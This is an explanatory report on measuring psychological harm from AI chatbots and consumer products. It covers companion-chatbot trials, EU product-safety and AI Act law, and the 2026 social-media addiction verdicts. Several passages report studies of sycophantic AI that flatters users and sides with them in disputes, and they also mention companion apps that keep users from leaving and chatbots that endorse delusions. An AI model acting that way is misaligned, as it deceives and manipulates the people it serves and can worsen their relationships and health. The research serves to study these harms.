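An earlier analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarise, found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had used ChatGPT for the same length of time. But the type of chatbot may itself affect how long people use it. If an engaging voice keeps people talking who would have given up on text, voice and text users with equal time are no longer comparable, and the benefit of random assignment is partly lost.

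Participants as a whole were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the chatbot caused either change. Of the 2,539 people who signed up, only 981 finished, and those who found the chatbot tedious or upsetting may have been more likely to leave. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any earlier change.

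#### A small group of emotional users

Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 ordinary ChatGPT users for up to three months. Each had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. Software labelled their conversations for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection, without any person reading them.

Even in this group, most people rarely showed most of these signs in their conversations. The signs were common only among the roughly 10% of people who showed them most often, a few of whom showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most users changed little over the period, while small groups became either more or less emotional. People who said in a linked survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend showed the signs more often.

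If dependence is concentrated in very few people, a trial can easily miss it. Each of the nine groups in the MIT and OpenAI trial had about 109 people, so a serious effect on one in a hundred would have involved about one person per group.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how often AI models tell people that they behaved badly in a dispute. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, 11 models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Because of how the posts were chosen, the models could only disagree with the forum by siding with the writer. But on general requests for advice, the models also endorsed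 the user's actions 47% more often than human advisers did.

The team then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the supportive AI compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

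| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the AI's response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The supportive AI made people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise or change, and they preferred it. Users of the supportive and critical versions were about equally likely to describe their version as objective or fair. A company that trains its models on user ratings would therefore have a reason to keep this behaviour.

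The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattery. In the second experiment, the alternative was a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who became more certain they were right may well have been right. The experiments measured what people intended just after the conversation, not whether anyone apologised.

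#### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, first asked people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. People wanted emotional support (d = 0.77) and reassurance about their own worth (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet a sycophantic chatbot provided more of both than a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides.

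In another experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

The main trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people in the United States. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with other people, but their preference for seeking advice from friends and family rather than the AI was 0.37 points weaker.

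Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A statistical analysis linked the smaller gap to lower satisfaction, but this is a correlation, and people who are unhappy with their friends may also rate a chatbot more generously. The main comparison also does not show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

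Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional experiment with 1,099 people to test another explanation, that flattery turns people against those they have quarrelled with. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. This gives some support to the suspicion that Cheng and colleagues found larger effects partly because of their critical chatbot.

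When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Nearly half chose one of the others, so a developer could offer a less flattering assistant and still keep some customers.

### Whether people follow AI advice

Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues in which people who had 20-minute conversations with an AI reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. The study's title, as cited in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), states that following the advice did not improve people's wellbeing.

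Willingness to follow advice is therefore a poor measure of its quality. Self-reports may also exaggerate the AI's influence, because a person who already planned to see a doctor can truthfully say that they did what the chatbot suggested. A lack of improvement is not evidence of harm, because much sensible advice, whether from people or machines, makes no measurable difference to wellbeing within a few weeks.

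People do not always follow AI advice. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, with advice from an AI or another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how they divided the money. People may have firmer views about charity than about a problem at work, and may follow advice more readily when they ask for it because they do not know what to do.

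### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

A chatbot may be the best support available to someone who has nobody to call at night. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions in which people explained why they turn to AI for support. Users valued AI because it was always available, did not judge them and placed no burden on their friends. Some used it to rehearse difficult conversations, which could strengthen their relationships with other people. Others described becoming dependent on it. People who post about AI on Reddit may not be typical users, so the discussions do not show how common each experience is.

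Several studies have reported less loneliness among people who use AI companions. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by De Freitas and others, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, and PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a similar result for one companion app. According to Fortune (2026), loneliness declined in a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot. That decline alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because people often join a programme when they feel especially lonely and would have felt somewhat better later anyway.

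The other studies differ in length and in what they compared the chatbot with.

| Study | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two weeks | Texting another student, or writing a journal | Less benefit from the chatbot than from another student |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | No significant difference between versions |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Colder chatbots | No significant difference in social health |

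The two four-week trials used general-purpose models, not companion apps, and compared chatbots with other chatbots. If all versions relieved loneliness equally, the comparisons would have shown no difference, so the null results do not rule out a benefit from using a chatbot compared with not using one.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester university students to text every day with a supportive chatbot called Sam, to text with a randomly chosen fellow student, or to write a short journal entry. Although the researchers had designed Sam using principles from relationship science, it did not bring the same benefits as the fellow student. Part of the advantage may be that a fellow student can become a friend. Universities could apply this finding by pairing up new students, but an isolated older person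 may have no such partner, and for them a chatbot might still be better than nothing.

### Reverse causation

Surveys often find that people who use companion chatbots are lonely, but this does not show that the chatbots made them lonely. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.ai users. Those with few social contacts who used the app to make virtual friends tended to have low wellbeing. Having few friends is an obvious reason both to feel bad and to look for company online, so the app may not be the cause, as the headline suggests it is.

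Researchers can investigate whether chatbot use increases loneliness or loneliness increases chatbot use by following the same people over time. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, which tested whether changes in chatbot use predicted later changes in loneliness, and the reverse.

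The answer depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both patterns could hold, with loneliness and chatbot use reinforcing each other. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Chatbot use could also precede loneliness without causing it. A divorce, for example, might lead someone to a chatbot within days and leave them isolated months later.

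The trial by Kirk and colleagues avoids this problem because it assigned participants to chatbots at random. But they talked for only five to ten minutes a day, far less than the heaviest users do. A more direct test would recruit people who already spend hours a day with a companion and randomly ask half of them to cut down for a few months. If those who cut down became less lonely than the rest, heavy use was probably contributing to their loneliness. If they became lonelier, the companion had been helping, although researchers would need to wait for any initial distress at cutting down to pass.

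### Whether "addiction" is the right word

People often use "addiction" loosely. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans said they were addicted to their phones. Clinically, addiction means that a person has lost control over something and continues despite serious harm, and screening scales for gambling and gaming are used to detect signs of this.

Kirk and colleagues found some similarities with addiction, mainly that users' pleasure fell while their sadness at parting from the chatbot grew. They also point to two differences. With drugs and gambling, higher doses usually produce stronger dependence, but the friendliest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately friendly one. People with severe addictions also continue despite harm, whereas a month with a friendly chatbot had no detectable effect on health, good or bad.

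The first difference is weaker evidence than it appears. The "dose" in this trial was the chatbot's manner, while the researchers fixed the amount of use at one short conversation each weekday, so participants had little opportunity to lose control of their use. Fang and colleagues did let people use ChatGPT as much as they liked, and a few used it far more than the study required, but their heavy use may have been a symptom of other problems.

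Kirk and colleagues think displacement may be a better description, where time with a chatbot crowds out sleep, exercise or friends. Displacement would also call for a different response, since people could keep using a chatbot as long as they protected time for other things. Experiments have not confirmed displacement either. Three weeks of sycophantic advice did not reduce the time people spent with others, and the drop in social contact among the heaviest ChatGPT users is only a correlation. Kirk and colleagues recruited from the general population, and they note that reports of mental health crises among vulnerable users suggest more direct harm.

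## How harm from consumer products is measured

Regulators and researchers estimate the harm from ordinary products in several ways, such as calculating the chance of an accident, counting injuries treated in hospitals and paying people to stop using a product. These methods work best for injuries that a doctor can see and date. For psychological harm, they often produce conflicting estimates of how many people a product affects and how badly. EU law now treats mental health as part of product safety, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health.

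### Multiplying the steps to an injury

When a safety authority in an EU country finds a dangerous product, it can alert the other countries through a system called Safety Gate. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out how officials decide how urgent the danger is. They describe the shortest path from a fault to an injury in three to five steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. They then combine the result with the severity of the injury.

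Suppose a folding chair has a weak hinge. An inspector estimates that the hinge has a 0.1 chance of failing during the chair's lifetime, that a failing hinge has a 0.05 chance of trapping a finger, and that it severs a trapped finger in 0.02 of cases. The probability that all three things happen is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Each estimate must be the probability of that step once the earlier steps have happened. Errors also multiply, so if all three estimates are twice as high as they should be, the final probability is eight times too high.

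Officials grade the injury from 1 (minor) to 4 (life-threatening) and look up the risk level in a grid. These are three of the grid's eight rows.

| Probability during the product's lifetime | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |

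The loss of a finger has severity 3 in an older EU guide, the Official Journal of the European Union's *EU Injury Severity Rating Table*. The chair's probability of 1 in 10,000 is exactly on the boundary between two rows. The upper row covers only probabilities above 1 in 10,000, so the chair belongs in the bottom row and counts as a medium risk. If the inspector raised the first estimate from 0.1 to 0.11, the chair would become a high risk. For a fatal injury, the same small change would turn a high risk into a serious one, the level that calls for rapid intervention.

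In earlier guidelines, the Commission applied the method to a hammer that might shatter. It estimated a 1 in 10 chance that the hammer would break, a 1 in 10 chance that a piece would then hit the user, a 1 in 3 chance that the piece would hit the head, and a 1 in 20 chance that it would hit an eye. Multiplied together, these give an overall probability of 1 in 6,000. Permanent loss of sight in one eye has severity 3, so the risk is high on the grid.

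The risk level in the grid does not depend on how many units a company has sold. A million of the folding chairs would sever about 100 fingers and a thousand would probably sever none, but both would get the same risk level. If a product could cause several different injuries, officials grade each one separately and use the highest level rather than adding them up. For some well-documented dangers, such as drawstrings around the neck of young children's clothes, they can presume a serious risk and skip the calculation.

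#### Whether the severity table covers psychological injury

None of the four severity levels mentions psychological injury. Level 2 covers harm that may need a hospital visit and limits a person's functioning for up to six months. Level 3 covers harm that normally requires hospitalisation and either impairs functioning for more than six months or causes a permanent loss of function. The older guide's list of injuries, which ranges from cuts to infections, has no row for psychological ones either. Its nearest entries are an epileptic seizure and "painters' disease", a form of nerve damage caused by solvents. It also lists "CNS depression", which means a dangerously slowed nervous system, not low mood.

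Officials could still apply the general descriptions to a mental illness. Depression that put someone in hospital and kept them off work for a year would fit level 3, and a suicide would fit level 4. A year of depression treated by a family doctor is harder to place, because it lasts long enough for level 3 but does not involve a hospital. The European Commission tells authorities to consider the victim's later quality of life as well as the medical care they need, which leaves some room for judgement.

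Mild harm cannot count as a serious risk on this grid, however common it is. If a product caused brief distress in more than half of its users, the risk level would be high at most.

### Counting injuries and complaints

Risk assessment tries to predict injuries, while surveillance counts those that have already happened. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission collects records from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. Staff code each injury by diagnosis, body part and the product involved. Each case has a statistical weight. For example, if a hospital represents 50 similar ones, each injury treated there counts as about 50. Adding up the weights gives a national estimate.

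The system has been useful for tracking injuries from small, powerful magnets sold as desk toys, which can pinch and perforate the bowel if a child swallows more than one. The commission estimated about 2,300 emergency visits a year for swallowed magnets from 2010 to 2013. The number fell to about 1,300 a year from 2014 to 2016, when regulators had forced most of these magnets off the market. After a court overturned the federal rule in late 2016, the number rose to about 2,400 a year. Because the injuries fell and rose with the availability of the product, the figures are good evidence that the magnets caused the injuries.

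A swallowed magnet shows up on an X-ray, but a patient who arrives at hospital after a panic attack has no comparable sign of what brought it on, and staff may not ask which products the patient had been using.

Drug regulators also rely on adverse-event reports, in which doctors, patients and companies describe problems that followed the use of a drug. Analysts check whether a problem appears more often in reports about one drug than in reports about others. They cannot calculate the risk of a problem from these reports, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and publicity can prompt more reports.

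Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, shows how such reports can mislead. After many reports of depression and suicidal behaviour, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added its strongest warning to the label in 2009. A randomised trial with 8,144 smokers, published in 2016, did not confirm the danger. Among people with a psychiatric history, 6.5% of those taking varenicline had a moderate or severe psychiatric problem, compared with 4.9% of those taking a placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the other smokers, the figures were 1.3% and 2.4%. The FDA removed the warning in December 2016. Giving up smoking can itself cause low mood, which may explain many of the original reports.

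According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), manufacturers of other consumer products must also give consumers a way to complain, investigate every safety complaint and keep a register. They must tell the authorities about any accident in which a product led to a death or to serious effects on someone's health, including temporary effects, and illnesses as well as injuries. Manufacturers can report only the accidents they know about, so reporting depends on people connecting their illness with the product.

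### Testing how addictive a product is

Before the FDA approves a drug that acts on the brain, it may ask for a test of abuse liability, meaning how likely people are to take the drug for pleasure or become dependent on it. Researchers recruit people who have used similar drugs recreationally. Each participant takes the new drug, a placebo and a drug with a known potential for abuse on separate days, without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like the effect on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, and whether they would take it again. The researchers compare the peak ratings for the three treatments.

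The second question is needed because liking and wanting can diverge. Tobacco researchers therefore also measure craving and willingness to pay. In a purchase task, smokers say how many cigarettes they would smoke in a day at different prices. Someone might smoke 20 if they were free, 10 at $1 each and none at $5. Researchers often fit the answers to a demand curve:

log₁₀ Q = log₁₀ Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1),

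where Q is the number of cigarettes at price C, Q₀ is the number when they are free, and k sets the range of the curve. The most important result is α, which measures how quickly demand falls as the price rises. A low α means that people keep buying even when the product becomes expensive.

Trials can also vary the ingredient thought to cause dependence. In a six-week trial reported in 2015, Eric Donny and colleagues randomly assigned 840 smokers to their usual brand or to cigarettes with different nicotine content. Those given cigarettes with the least nicotine (0.4 milligrams per gram of tobacco) smoked an average of 14.9 a day by the end, while those given a normal amount (15.8 milligrams) smoked 21.3. Low-nicotine cigarettes also reduced dependence and craving. In January 2025, the FDA proposed limiting nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram.

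Abuse liability is a property of a product and does not measure how much harm it does. Many people crave coffee and would pay a lot for it, but it seriously harms few of them. To estimate harm, researchers have to combine tests of abuse liability with evidence on what happens to regular users.

### Screening scales and disability weights

Gambling researchers usually measure harm with questionnaires. The most common is the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions about the past year, such as whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose or felt guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), for a maximum of 27. A total of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 to 7 means moderate risk, and 8 or more means problem gambling.

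Estimates from this scale depend heavily on how researchers recruit and question people. In a 2021 health survey in England, 0.3% of adults scored 8 or more. In the Gambling Commission's 2023 survey of Great Britain, 2.5% did. Much of the difference probably comes from the survey methods rather than a rise in harm. People who gamble may be more willing to answer a survey about gambling, and they may admit more online than to an interviewer in their home.

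A screening score says how many people may have a problem but not how much health they lose. Disability weights try to measure this on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers derive the weights by asking people to compare descriptions of different conditions. The total loss for a population is then

years of healthy life lost = number of people × disability weight × years with the condition.

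In 2016, Matthew Browne and colleagues estimated weights for gamblers in the Australian state of Victoria: 0.13 for low risk, 0.29 for moderate risk and 0.44 for problem gambling. With these weights, 100,000 low-risk gamblers would lose 13,000 years of healthy life in a year, and 10,000 problem gamblers would lose 4,400. Browne and colleagues found that low-risk gamblers accounted for about half of all gambling harm in the state, and problem gamblers for only about 15%.

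That finding supports measures aimed at all gamblers instead of only the worst affected, but it depends on the lowest weight being right. A weight of 0.13 is about the same as the one the Global Burden of Disease study gives to moderate anxiety disorder. Sometimes feeling guilty about a bet is enough to put someone in the low-risk group, and such people seem unlikely to be as badly off, on average, as those with an anxiety disorder. If the true weight were 0.03, the 100,000 low-risk gamblers in the example would lose 3,000 years, fewer than the problem gamblers lose.

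#### Gaming disorder

Doctors broadly accept that gambling can be addictive, but they have debated video games for longer. The World Health Organization (WHO) includes gaming disorder in its International Classification of Diseases. The American Psychiatric Association lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study. *Virtual Worlds and Well-being* (Barreda Ángeles, Amendola and colleagues, 2025) compares the two definitions. The WHO definition requires that a person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority, continues despite problems and has significant impairment in daily life. The American definition requires any five of nine criteria, such as withdrawal symptoms, failed attempts to stop and lying about time spent gaming.

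Two people can therefore meet the American definition while sharing only one criterion. One of the nine criteria is gaming to improve one's mood, which many healthy players also do.

Estimates of the disorder's prevalence vary even more than those for gambling. In a meta-analysis of adolescents described by Barreda Ángeles and colleagues, estimates from single studies ranged from 0.5% to 19.9%, and the pooled estimate was 4.6%. Two later meta-analyses, which covered more age groups, produced estimates of 3.05% and 3.3%. The first fell to 1.96% when limited to high-quality studies, and the second fell to 2.4% when limited to representative samples. Estimates varied partly because studies used different questionnaires, most of which were developed for adults.

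Critics of the gaming disorder diagnosis, including a group of scholars who wrote to the WHO in 2016, argued that the research was too weak and that doctors might treat a symptom of some other problem. People with gaming disorder often also have depression, anxiety or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Since most studies questioned people only once, they cannot show which problem came first. Supporters can reply that the same is true of many accepted diagnoses, and that a person who has lost a job through gaming needs help whatever the original cause.

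### Taking the product away

If users of a product are distressed, the distress may have come before the use. A randomised trial can avoid this problem by asking some users to stop. Researchers have done this mainly with social media, by paying people to deactivate their accounts. The outcome is usually a score that combines answers to questions about happiness, depression and anxiety.

In the largest study of deactivating social media, published by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in 2025, about 35,000 Americans deactivated Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. One group did so for six weeks and the control group for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Both are far below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.06 means a random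 person who left Facebook has about a 52% chance of feeling better than a random person in the control group, compared with 50% if leaving had no effect.

Exploratory results suggested that the Facebook effect came mostly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect mostly from women under 25, although researchers who examine many groups will find some differences by chance.

Results from other trials differ on whether there is any average benefit. An earlier experiment by Allcott and others found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations after four weeks without Facebook, but participants also knew less about the news. A 2025 meta-analysis by Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten studies with 4,674 participants and found that abstaining from social media had no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

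Participants in these trials know whether they have stopped using the product, a problem that drug trials can avoid. Someone who expects to feel better offline may report feeling better for that reason. Volunteers who will give up an app for a modest payment may also be less attached to it than people who refuse.

Removing a product from long-standing users may not reveal how it affected them when they first started using it. Susanne Baumgartner argues in the report by Barreda Ángeles and colleagues that people adapt to digital media, so the strongest effects may come early and then fade. She recommends studying first-time users. In the same report, Lukas Gunschera and colleagues argue that researchers should examine the quality and context of what people do online, not just the amount of use. A deactivation trial, for example, would treat an hour of messages from friends the same as an hour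 of abuse from strangers.

The effect of leaving a platform also depends on whether everyone else leaves. In a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, university students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. People can therefore be willing to pay a lot for a product more because they fear being left out than because they enjoy it.

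### Experiments on manipulative design

Companies can also harm customers through dark patterns, which are website or app designs that trick or pressure people into choices against their interests. Researchers test these designs by showing people different versions of the same offer and comparing what they choose.

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on almost 2,000 Americans in a study published in 2021. They told participants that they had been enrolled in a data-protection plan and would soon have to pay for it. When people could simply accept or decline, 11% kept the plan. With mild dark patterns, such as a decline option that read "other options", 26% kept it. With aggressive ones, which made people read several screens of warnings before they could refuse, 42% did. The aggressive version made people angry but the mild version did not, so complaints would be a poor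 guide to the mild version's effects. The same problem arose with companion apps, where the reply that was most effective at keeping people talking after they said goodbye put few of them off.

In a 2022 study for the European Commission, researchers posing as customers found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers (*Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment*, 2023). The most common were hiding information or making one option much more prominent, preselecting options, nagging, making cancellation difficult and forcing people to register. The 97% figure measures how widespread the practices are, not how many people they harm. A pre-ticked box for a newsletter counts as much as one that commits the customer to a year of payments.

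The study also included experiments on consumers' decisions. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *A rise in unfair online commercial practices in the European Union* reports that dark patterns and manipulative personalisation led people to make choices they would not otherwise have made. One partner, BrainSigns, specialises in recording brain activity and other bodily responses, but the main findings concern choices. Bodily arousal alone would not be evidence of harm.

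These experiments give good evidence that a design changes behaviour, because the versions differ only in design. They usually end when the participant clicks, so they do not measure whether anyone later regretted the choice, lost sleep over it or ran out of money.

### What the law counts as psychological harm

Three EU laws cover psychological harm from consumer products or AI systems, each with a different threshold.

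| Law | Purpose | Psychological harm it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Keeping dangerous products off the market | Risks to mental health, such as depression, anxiety or poor sleep |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensating injured people | Medically recognised damage to psychological health |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Banning harmful manipulation by AI systems | Significant harm that has resulted or is reasonably likely |

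The widest definition comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024. Its preamble quotes the WHO's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and states that manufacturers of digitally connected products should consider risks to mental health, especially for children. Manufacturers assessing a product must also consider any ability it has to learn or evolve.

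In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission states that products include apps and software such as chatbots, and that their design should not impair people's cognitive abilities or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law. Under the guidelines, however, safety authorities may have to assess a risk of anxiety using a severity table that does not list anxiety.

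Authorities can act under this regulation before anyone has been hurt. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, sets the rules for compensation after an injury. It covers software and treats "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as a personal injury. Under its preamble, the damage must be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health and be of a kind that could require therapy or treatment, with the WHO's classification of diseases as a guide. A person could therefore claim for a diagnosed anxiety disorder but not for being upset for a weekend.

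The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date lawmakers corrected in May 2026. Nicolas (2026) likewise tells German consumers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Some older products may fall under the rules later, because a substantial change through a software update or an AI system's continued learning counts as a new release.

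Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the company refuses. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product.

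A warning does not make a defective product safe. Courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, taking into account the group the company intended it for. An unusually sensitive claimant may therefore have a real psychiatric injury and still lose the case.

#### Significant harm under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some AI systems outright, and its conditions are the hardest to meet. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions that must all hold:

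1. A company places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

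According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators weigh the harm's severity, context and any cumulative effects, so several small harms might together be significant. The guidelines set no numerical threshold, such as a number of symptoms or weeks of illness. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and partly subjective.

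The EU ban on manipulative AI can apply even if the company did not intend the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. If such behaviour is incidental, the ban does not apply as long as the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm that is reasonably likely. Under the wording of the article, distress alone is not enough, because the harm has to follow from a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. A system that made its users miserable without changing their decisions would fall outside the ban, but could still be dangerous under the product safety rules.

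### The social-media addiction trials of 2026

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge how similar lawsuits might turn out. The verdict was worth $6 million, Law360 reported in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

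The plaintiff's lawyers argued that the companies had made her ill by designing features to keep children scrolling. Focusing on design helped them legally, because a US federal law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It also meant that they had to show the jury a link between her illness and the design of the apps, and could not simply point to upsetting videos or messages.

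Meta's lawyers argued that her difficulties had other causes, pointing to childhood problems in her medical records that had nothing to do with Instagram. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that clinical addiction differs from problematic use. As with gaming disorder, people can lose sleep and neglect their schoolwork over an app without meeting the criteria for any recognised diagnosis, so the word "addiction" was also in dispute.

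Under California law, the plaintiff had to show that the platforms were a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that they contributed to it in more than a trivial way. They did not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. A difficult childhood therefore did not rule out liability, and might even have made a child more vulnerable to the apps. Jurors in a civil case also decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is a much lower standard than scientists use when they call a result significant.

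The verdict is compatible with the tiny average effects in deactivation trials, because a small minority could be seriously harmed even when the average effect is tiny. But a verdict about one person does not show how many others the platforms have harmed, and a different jury could weigh the same medical history differently.

A jury in New Mexico had reached a verdict against Meta the day before. The state's attorney general had sued under consumer-protection law, accusing the company of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The case centred on the company's conduct and statements, so it did not depend on tracing one person's illness to an app.

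Meta and Google asked for a new trial or for a judgment in their favour despite the Los Angeles jury's verdict (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge rejected the requests on 9 June, and MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) confirms that the companies were held liable for designing their services to be addictive. Meta appealed a month later (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), so a higher court may still reverse the result.

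## Whether product-harm methods work for content that changes with each user

Most methods for measuring harm from products depend on everyone getting much the same product. When content changes with each user, researchers can often compare the systems that generate it instead, as several trials have done. Rare harm is a harder problem. A trial of 1,000 people would probably miss a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users, but at that rate, 100,000 people would be harmed among a billion users.

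### Different content for every user

Safety officials assessing a folding chair can assume that one chair is much like another. But on the same evening, ChatGPT may give one user a soup recipe and encourage another to stop taking medication. Injury surveillance would record both under one product, so the resulting rate would be an average over very different experiences.

The EU's method of multiplying the steps to an injury is easy to misapply here, because the people most likely to draw a harmful reply may also be the most easily harmed by it. Suppose 1% of users are prone to delusions. The chatbot endorses a delusional idea for half of these users, and a tenth of those who get the endorsement become seriously ill. Among everyone else, the chatbot endorses such an idea for 1%, and 1 in 10,000 of those become ill. The overall risk is

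0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

An official who averaged each step over all users before multiplying would get 0.0149 × 0.0011, or about 1 in 61,000. For an injury of severity 3, that mistake would lower the risk rating from high to medium. Officials can avoid it by calculating the risk separately for each group of users, but they would need to know who is vulnerable and how the chatbot behaves with them.

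### Counting exposure

Tobacco researchers can measure exposure by counting cigarettes. Minutes and messages are much poorer measures of exposure to a chatbot, because an hour of help with a spreadsheet counts the same as an hour of praise for a delusion.

Researchers with access to chat logs can count something more specific, such as replies that endorse a false belief. Software has to do most of this counting, and it makes mistakes, as it did with the logs of delusional spirals. Asking users can't easily replace these counts. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people's impressions of how intimate their conversations were did not correspond to the number of personal details in their messages.

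### Products that change during a study

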